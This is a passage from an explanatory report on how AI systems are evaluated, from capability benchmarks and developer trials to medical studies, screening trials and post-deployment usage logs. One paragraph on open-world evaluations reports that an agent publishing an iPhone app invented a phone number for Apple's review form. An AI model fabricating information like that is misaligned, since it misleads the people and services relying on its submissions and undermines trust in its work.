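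To turn a success rate into a saving, the architecture practice needs two more numbers. Let *T* be the hours that a person needs to do the task alone, *c* the hours it takes to brief the model and check its work, and *p* the chance that the work is acceptable. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time per task is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

The model saves time only if briefing it and checking its work take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need for the task. On a seven-hour task with a 74% success rate, the limit is 5.2 hours. On an average RLI project, which takes a person 29 hours and has a 15.8% success rate, the limit is 4.6 hours. The limits are close despite the very different success rates, but a 29-hour project usually needs much more checking than a seven-hour task.

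The formula also assumes that the checker notices every failure. In one RLI project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which only someone who opened the model would have noticed. The Center for AI Safety also tested an automated judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. A practice that uses one AI system to check another's drawings could also accept faulty work.

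### Predicting one benchmark from another

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) tested whether a set of tasks costing under $1,000 could predict results on the economic benchmark GDPval. The paper estimates that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. For the cheaper set, a language model played the part of workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations and wrote 50 requests for each. Another language model judged ten systems' replies against those of a reference model. Within each occupation, the rank correlation between these scores and GDPval scores averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. At that level, the two sets of scores typically put about three in four pairs of models in the same order.

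That is useful for a cheap substitute, but ten models is a small sample, and the researchers left out some expensive frontier models. Their requests also test single chatbot replies, whereas GDPval requires finished work and tool use.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether economic benchmarks measure anything that general ones do not. The data came from a public leaderboard with 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, including GDPval. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu applied factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. One factor dominated, and newer models scored higher on it. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in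 advance.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. So a single number loses some information, even though the economic benchmarks do not amount to a separate ability. Both results can hold because a shared signal too weak to form a separate factor can still improve predictions. But the gain from using three factors disappeared with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, and it was at least as large for the non-economic benchmarks. Since the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, the test also does not show whether academic tests alone would predict as well.

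A ranking that mixes models released many months apart partly reflects their age, so a buyer learns more by comparing models that came out at about the same time.

Both studies predict one benchmark from another, and neither has data on what happened when people used the models at work. A score that correlates with a benchmark may not correlate with the real-world results that the benchmark predicts. Suppose GDPval had a correlation of 0.67 with profit per project. A cheaper benchmark that has a correlation of 0.67 with GDPval could then have any correlation with profit from about −0.1 to 1. Only data on profit could narrow that range.

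### Measured speed and felt speed

A randomised trial can measure results in real use directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

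Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. If the researchers had only surveyed the developers, they would have reported a large gain.

Benchmarking the same models could not have revealed this, because a benchmark includes no developer who already knows the code. In the formula, *T* was unusually low for these developers, but they still had to brief the model and check its output. The researchers examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the result, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. The trial had 16 developers, too few to show how programmers in general fared, let alone people new to a codebase.

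The tools have also changed a great deal since early 2025. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial may have understated the time saved.

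Brand and Burnham, writing in the same month, assumed that programmers had recently become faster at parts of their work and were spending more time planning, delegating and checking. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how current tools affect speed. But the gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to distrust buyers' and users' own estimates.

### Why scores can be too high or too low

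*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why a benchmark can overstate or understate what a system will do in use. Scores can be too high because benchmarks need precise tasks and automatic grading, and developers can train a model to do any task specified that precisely. Test questions or close paraphrases also often leak into training data. Scoring rules can reward the wrong habits too. On a multiple-choice medical test, a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty, although guessing can harm a doctor's decision. Benchmarks also leave out much of the complexity of real work, such as vague instructions.

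When capability scores understate what AI can do in real use, the cause is often an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human or because it reaches a request limit. A person could clear such an obstacle in seconds, but not across hundreds of test runs. Large benchmarks also have to limit spending on each task. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having its Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions, and no benchmark could spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks.

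Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend open-world evaluations alongside benchmarks. An evaluator gives an agent one long task in a realistic setting, helps it past incidental obstacles and studies the record of what it did. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

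The method has serious weaknesses. Other groups may not be able to reproduce a run, and one attempt per system is too few to rank systems. Human help can make an agent look more independent than it is. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a system succeeds on 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure. The same system could therefore be dangerous in the hands of an attacker, who needs one success, but of little use to a business that needs every job done properly.

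The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, concludes that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It calls this the evaluation gap.

### What a score does support

Capability scores are good evidence for early warning. One success shows that a task is possible at a known cost, and others may soon do it more cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents may soon submit apps in bulk and app store operators need time to prepare for spam. Generous budgets and human help are appropriate in tests for early warning, since the aim is to find out what a system can do at its best.

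Evaluators can also use scores to compare models if they test them on the same tasks with equally good set-ups. Rankings can be accurate even when the scores themselves are too inaccurate to use. The automated judge for RLI greatly overstated the newest models' success rates but put the models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Scores are no longer useful for comparison once a benchmark is too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

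Ruling out a capability is harder, because a low score may reflect a weak test, as with the one-hour limit on the early RLI. Even with a good set-up, the number of attempts matters. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3%. That may be reassuring if the worry is a single accident, but at 3%, someone who can try 20 times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The conclusion also applies only to the model version and tools that the evaluators tested.

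## Testing effects on people before wide deployment

A model can pass every capability test and still leave its users no better off, because people may leave out information it needs or misread its answers. Researchers can look for such effects before wide release. The cheapest method is to have another AI system play the user. Laboratory experiments, including most studies of political persuasion, recruit real people but give them set tasks. Randomised trials in real settings, such as METR's trials with developers or trials in classrooms, measure what happens when people do their own work or receive their usual care. These trials are the most realistic method, but usually the slowest and most expensive.

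### Simulated users

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and several universities released in October 2026, relies entirely on simulated users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, describe the procedure:

1. Experts propose constructs, such as emotional dependence, and the team takes others from existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 drafts metrics from this material and researchers check them. Each metric names one behaviour that a reader could spot in a conversation, and labels it desirable or undesirable. The 26 benchmarks in the suite contain 809 metrics, 460 for desirable behaviour and 349 for undesirable behaviour.
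2. GPT-5.6 Sol writes three situations for each metric. Each situation has a teenage and an adult version, which makes 4,854 scenarios.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user in every scenario with each of ten models. This produces 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. The simulated user has secret instructions to try to make the model fail, and makes certain planned moves at set points.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna reads each conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred, without knowing whether it counts as desirable.
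5. The tested model passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided an undesirable one.

In one scenario, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course. In the third turn, the learner might stress that the enrolment deadline is close. The model passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options, but not if it only compares the courses for them.

The ten models tested were current ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for that. Models differed much more in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour (29.8% to 68.4%) than in how often they showed desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%). On physical health, they passed 72.9% of the tests for desirable behaviour but only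 34.9% of those for undesirable behaviour, largely because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that the two kinds of metric test different behaviours, so the gap between the overall rates doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful.

### How reliable the model judge is

A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed some of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall shares of yes and no but gave those answers at random:

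kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. The judge's agreement was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

An error rate of one in six could greatly change the headline results. Suppose the experts were always right and the same error rate applied throughout. If all the errors went in one direction, the true figure behind the 68.7% could be as low as 52% or as high as 85%. If the judge instead misread passes and failures at the same rate, the true figure would be about 78%, because random errors pull a score towards 50%. The published 95% confidence interval of 66.2% to 71.0% is much narrower because it covers only the choice of metrics, not errors by the judge or variation from running the conversations again.

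The experts covered only 18 of the 809 metrics, so the judge may do better or worse on the rest. On the four metrics for which several experts read the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed only 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, with the lowest agreement on whether a model had supported a learner step by step. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases where reasonable people disagree, which a better judge model wouldn't fix.

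The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test. It came second on desirable behaviour, just behind the related GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, came third. These may be the best models, but a judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. Scoring the same conversations with a judge from another company would help distinguish between these explanations.

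### Behaviour or impact?

The argument for calling ImpactBench a measure of impact is that its metrics come from research on what helps and harms people. For example, some studies link unguided reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking. If a behaviour causes harm, a model that avoids it should do less harm, and a developer can correct the behaviour before release. Simulation can also cover situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as giving a suicidal teenager a chatbot that might respond badly.

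Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that ImpactBench, despite its name, "measures behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* adds that the scores do not estimate how often a behavior "occurs in ordinary use".

The failure rate in these tests could be much higher than the rate in real use, because the simulated users often put pressure on the model. The team's own experts rated a sample of the conversations and judged that the pressure was significant or extreme in 70.9% of them. The models failed 46.9% of the tests for undesirable behaviour. If only one real conversation in a hundred involved similar pressure, and models failed at the same rate in those but behaved well in all the others, the behaviour would occur in about 0.5% of real conversations.

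How a behaviour affects people is also uncertain. In one conversation, a simulated user torn between a stable job and an offer in another city pressed GPT-5.6 Terra for a definite answer until the model said to turn the offer down. ImpactBench treats this as a failure because the model took over the decision. A real person might follow the advice and regret it, ignore it, or find that a blunt opinion made their own preference clear. The metrics on medical advice raise a similar problem, because a chatbot's diagnosis may harm someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor but help someone who has no doctor to see. Some harms, such as growing dependence or loss of skill, take months to develop and can't appear in a six-turn conversation.

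ImpactBench is therefore best understood as a test of behaviour that experts believe causes impact. In the grid of domains and stages, its scores belong near the capability column rather than under effects on users, although they measure what models tend to do, not just what they can do. The scores are useful for comparing models and for checking whether an update has made a model pushier or more flattering. They are much weaker evidence that people who use the higher-scoring model end up better off.

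An experiment could test whether the behaviour a metric measures affects people. Researchers would randomly assign people to two versions of the same model, one of them instructed to avoid that behaviour, and compare how the people fared. This is better than comparing two of the ten models, which differ in too many other ways. Researchers could then drop metrics from the total if the behaviours they measure made no difference to people.

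Some metrics may need fixing before use. In a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test for undesirable behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules and verdicts before attributing all of the failures to the models.

### Real people using a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models alone, people with models, and people without them on the same medical problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

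The Oxford-led team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. It randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

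| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Higher than people with a model | No significant difference from people with a model |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The result for the level of care is less certain because, with 600 responses in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about eight percentage points. It could have missed a smaller benefit or harm from the models.

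When the models worked alone with the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In the transcripts of their conversations with participants, they mentioned one only about 69% of the time, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information.

The second loss, from 69% to under 34.5%, came when participants gave their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other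 to lie down in a dark room.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on that scenario.

### Did simulated patients predict real ones?

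The Oxford team also repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

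A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hardest. For the level of care, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real participants scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the scores showed no visible relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is possible. Even so, the results don't support replacing people with simulated patients.

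ImpactBench uses a much newer model to simulate users, which its designers chose after experts compared six candidates for realism in a blind test. The experts later rated 81.4% of the sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic. But a conversation can look realistic to an expert without resembling what most users would type, and the patients GPT-4o simulated might have passed the same check. A stronger test would follow the Oxford design and compare the results of real and simulated people in the same scenarios.

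Laboratory experiments can mislead too. The Oxford participants were not ill or frightened, and received £2.25 each whether or not they chose well. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has much more reason to keep asking questions. The models dated from 2024, and data collection ended that October. Current models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, but only a new experiment can show whether this helps their users. Such an experiment need not be expensive or slow. Payments to the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, and collecting the data took under two months, though writing the scenarios also took seven doctors' time.

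### Novices in a laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. This design can show whether a model helps people find and apply information, but not whether they can then do the work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made a similar comparison in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of practical tasks. The researchers trained all of them to use language models, then randomly assigned them to work with the internet only or with the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. The researchers chose the models for their results on relevant biology benchmarks.

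The main outcome was completing the core series of tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from roughly nine percentage points worse to six points better. The result rules out the possibility that these models made most novices competent, but not that they nearly doubled a small chance of success.

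Most participants failed with or without a model, and a trial may not detect real help from a model if its task is too hard for nearly everyone. Measuring how far each person got, as well as who finished, makes better use of a small sample. The result applies only to novices and to models that are now more than a year old.

### Diagnosing written cases

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) directs a language model to work like a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the original version, which can run on different models. The paper's test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and asks for further details or tests. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. This is closer to medical practice than an exam question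 that lists every relevant fact, because the doctor or system has to decide what to find out.

In the 2025 results, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 physicians were too few to support broad conclusions.

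The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addresses this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. References thus narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

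The comparison still depends on who the doctors were. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes them as general physicians, who would normally send a very puzzling patient to a specialist, and the study did not include specialist teams. The study shows that the system is very good at working through written cases, but scores on them can't show whether patients would recover sooner if their doctors used it.

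Another study came closer to practice by using real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model cases from an emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Real records are messier than cases prepared for a journal, but these patients had already been treated, so the model's suggestions could not help or harm them.

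Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. That would test whether MAI-DxO stays accurate when patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, which was the first problem in the Oxford study. To find out whether using the system improves care, researchers would also need to let it influence treatment for some patients and not others.

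### A trial in a screening programme

A Swedish trial tested the effects of AI-supported breast cancer screening before wide deployment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other group, an image-analysis AI system from that period sorted the examinations into those that needed one reader and those that needed two. It also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

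The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 82 and 93 women). The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the confidence interval excluded an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit was 1.18, an 18% increase, which just met this condition. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this outcome, but did not show that it reduced interval cancers. If the true rates were exactly those observed, a trial would need nearly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

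Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all known cancers (its sensitivity), 80.5% compared with 73.8% without AI. This is encouraging, but part of the increase may not benefit patients. Combining these percentages with the interval cancer rates gives about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it. The number of women whose cancer was missed by screening fell by much less, about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may have been ones that would never have caused trouble, or ones that would have surfaced only after the two years, for which earlier treatment might have helped. Further rounds of screening would help to show which.

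Microsoft's simulation could not have produced any of these results. Each of its cases has a known diagnosis, whereas in Sweden nobody knew which women had a cancer that the radiologists had missed until it appeared later. The simulation also includes only sick people, so it provides little information about false alarms among the healthy. The great majority of the Swedish women did not have cancer, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of those women in both groups. Most importantly, the trial compared two ways of running a clinic, including how radiologists responded when the AI marked an area as suspicious. It assigned women to the two groups at random, so the AI is the most likely explanation for any difference too large to be luck.

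Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but even this trial measured only an indicator of whether it does, interval cancers. A trial large and long enough to measure deaths would take many more years.

The main drawback of such a realistic trial is that it takes a long time. Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and publication in January 2026, and a developer may replace a language model several times in one year. A clinic can partly make up for this by running each new version on stored X-rays from women whose later health is known. That would show whether the new version spots more of the missed cancers, but not whether radiologists would trust its marks.

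## Collecting evidence after deployment

A trial covers only the people and uses that its designers chose. Once a system is in wide use, other evidence builds up on company servers and in school records, opinion polls and complaints. Post-deployment monitoring means continually collecting such data on how people use a system and what effects that use has. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for monitoring in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs, and to notice unexpected consequences.

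### Three groups of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort this evidence into three groups. Information on model integration and usage shows which products run on a model, and which industries and regions use them. Application usage information shows what people do with a particular product. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society. For an AI mathematics tutor, the groups might look like this:

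| Group | Example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Which school products run on a given model, and in which regions | The company that hosts the model |
| Application use | How often pupils ask for hints, and after which mistakes | The company that makes the tutor |
| Impacts and incidents | Unaided test marks, complaints about harmful answers | Schools, exam bodies, pupils and parents |

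Stein and colleagues mainly want governments to link the groups that hold data, because each group's data shows little by itself. The tutor company can count pupils' requests for help but doesn't know their marks, while the school knows the marks but not the requests. Linked records could show whether pupils who ask for more help do better. They wouldn't show whether the help was the cause, since keen pupils may both ask for more help and learn more.

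Most of the information comes from five sources: providers' usage logs, surveys, incident reports, official statistics and field studies.

### Analysing logs without reading them

A usage log is a provider's record of what people asked its system to do and how it responded. It includes requests that people might forget or hide in a survey. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. But a log can't show whether an answer changed a vote, and conversations often contain private details that users don't expect staff to read.

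Anthropic therefore has Claude do the reading. Its tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), condenses conversations into what Anthropic calls topic clusters, which analysts can study without seeing the text. The company also uses this approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) followed four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The researchers drew a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer app, and a million records from the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. All of them dated from 13 to 20 November 2025.
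2. **Classification.** Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each one, such as how long a competent professional would have needed for the task.
3. **Matching.** The system assigned conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations.
4. **Aggregation.** Analysts saw only totals. The system dropped any country or task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. For topics that it found in the conversations themselves, the minimum was 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

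Each step limits what the results can show. A conversation matched to a software task may come from a student correcting homework rather than a programmer. The minimum counts hide rare uses. A use that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in the sample, and the system would drop it, however harmful it was. API requests aren't linked to one another, so if a school's tutoring software ran on Claude, Anthropic would see separate exchanges rather than a pupil's whole session.

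To check the classifications, researchers compared some of Claude's answers with a person's. For Claude.ai, they could use only a small set of conversations whose users had sent feedback, which gives staff permission to read them. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. They wanted "directional accuracy", which is enough to tell that one kind of task is more complex than another, but not enough to make the exact figures reliable. With a million conversations, sampling error on a percentage is at most about 0.1 percentage points. The classifier's errors could be many times larger, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce them.

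Replacing the model that classifies conversations can also make users' behaviour appear to change when it hasn't. Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked with Claude, rather than simply handing it a task, rose from 47% to 52%. In the same period, Anthropic added product features and replaced its classifier. The company had earlier found that such a replacement has modest effects, but a modest effect could still account for much of a five-point rise. Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations would show how much of the rise came from the replacement.

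### From conversations to a productivity forecast

The January edition introduced five "economic primitives", which are simple measures of how people use Claude: the complexity of the task, the skills of the user and the AI, the purpose of the conversation, how much autonomy Claude has, and whether the task succeeds. Of the Claude.ai conversations, 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. Claude rated 67% of these conversations successful, compared with 49% of API records. It estimated that the average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with Claude.

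Anthropic had already used such time estimates to forecast how much widespread use of AI could add to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. The gain on each task is

gain = ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The forecast weights each task's gain by its share of wages and adds them up, which gave 1.8 percentage points a year. This assumes that every attempt works, so in January the researchers multiplied each gain by Claude's success rate on that task.

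| Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Based on Claude.ai | Based on the API |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted for success and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Allowing for failure cut the forecast by a third on the Claude.ai data and by nearly half on the API data. The forecast in the last row also assumes that the tasks in a job depend on one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), so the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from those it does. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom.

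Multiplying by the success rate may still overstate the gain. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to ten minutes and succeeds 67% of the time. This adjustment lowers the gain from 1.79 to 1.20, which is equivalent to the task taking 18 minutes on average. But if the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the average is 10 + 0.33 × 60, or about 30 minutes, and the gain is 0.70. Anthropic's adjustment makes more sense if workers use AI only for the parts of a task that it does well.

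The forecast depends even more on a less visible choice, which is how often a task must appear to be counted. Anthropic set the cut-off at 200 appearances in the million conversations because that reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8 points a year. Lowering the cut-off to 15 raises the forecast to roughly 5 points a year.

Claude also produces the two time estimates and grades its own success. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that METR checked the time estimates and found that they correlate with how long developers took in an earlier study. This supports Claude's ranking of tasks by length, but not the size of the savings it estimates. If Claude doubled its estimate of every unaided time, the correlation would stay the same, but the estimated gain on each task would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. The success ratings are harder to check because the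 log ends when the user leaves. A conversation may look successful even if the code fails the next day or the pupil has learned nothing.

### One company's users

A week of data can also be unrepresentative of the year. Anthropic (2026) took its next sample in February, when coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. For the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic samples conversations every day. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic also classifies what people take away from a conversation in the June edition, most commonly explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

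However often usage is sampled, the sample cannot include people who have stopped using Claude. In the February data, people who had joined at least six months earlier had success rates about five percentage points higher than newer users, and about three points higher when the two groups did the same narrow tasks. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better. But if people who get poor results tend to give up, the average success rate of those who remain will rise even if nobody learns anything. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and a survey of former users could help to solve it.

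Claude's users also don't represent AI users in general. About a third of Claude.ai conversations involve computing or mathematical tasks. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists "Everyone's using AI to code" as a myth. It reports that about 29% of ChatGPT use is practical guidance, including tutoring, which makes up roughly 10% of messages. These figures come from a study of ChatGPT's logs by OpenAI and Harvard researchers. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports their estimate that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, with people aged 18 to 25 sending nearly half of the messages. The study excluded minors, so a school authority could learn little about its pupils from these results.

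A finding is more convincing if it appears in several companies' logs. Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude's use in poorer countries than in richer ones, and notes that Microsoft found a similar pattern for AI use in school.

Companies also decide what to look for. The AI Observatory, an independent project, pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, in which about 5,000 people had used 52 models between 2023 and 2025. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that the team found the work filter from Anthropic's Index would have removed 48% of these conversations. Of those removed, 16.7% included sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that two companies' recent usage reports don't mention erotic content.

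The 48% shows that the filter, which Anthropic built for economic questions, is narrow. It doesn't show that the company hid anything, since the January report did count personal use. But the work-related results leave out much of what people discuss with chatbots, so they don't describe AI use as a whole. The Observatory has its own biases, since people may hold back their most sensitive conversations when they donate data.

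Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the products they describe, so they benefit from evidence that people find those products useful. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, who co-leads the Observatory, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports.

### Surveys of users and the public

Surveys can reach former users and people who have never used AI, and can ask about consequences that don't appear in logs. But people misjudge their own experience, as the developers in METR's study did when they wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. Survey results also depend on who answers. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Despite its size, the sample excludes non-users and over-represents people willing to spend time talking to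 an AI.

The June edition of the Economic Index combines the two kinds of evidence by linking the survey answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. People who delegated whole tasks most often were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. That could be because delegating benefits them, or because enthusiasts delegate more. Respondents were far from typical. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women.

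Logs and surveys can also give different results because logs record how often people do an activity, while surveys can measure how important they think it is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions, of which 33.7% involved data analysis. Scientists in a survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing it.

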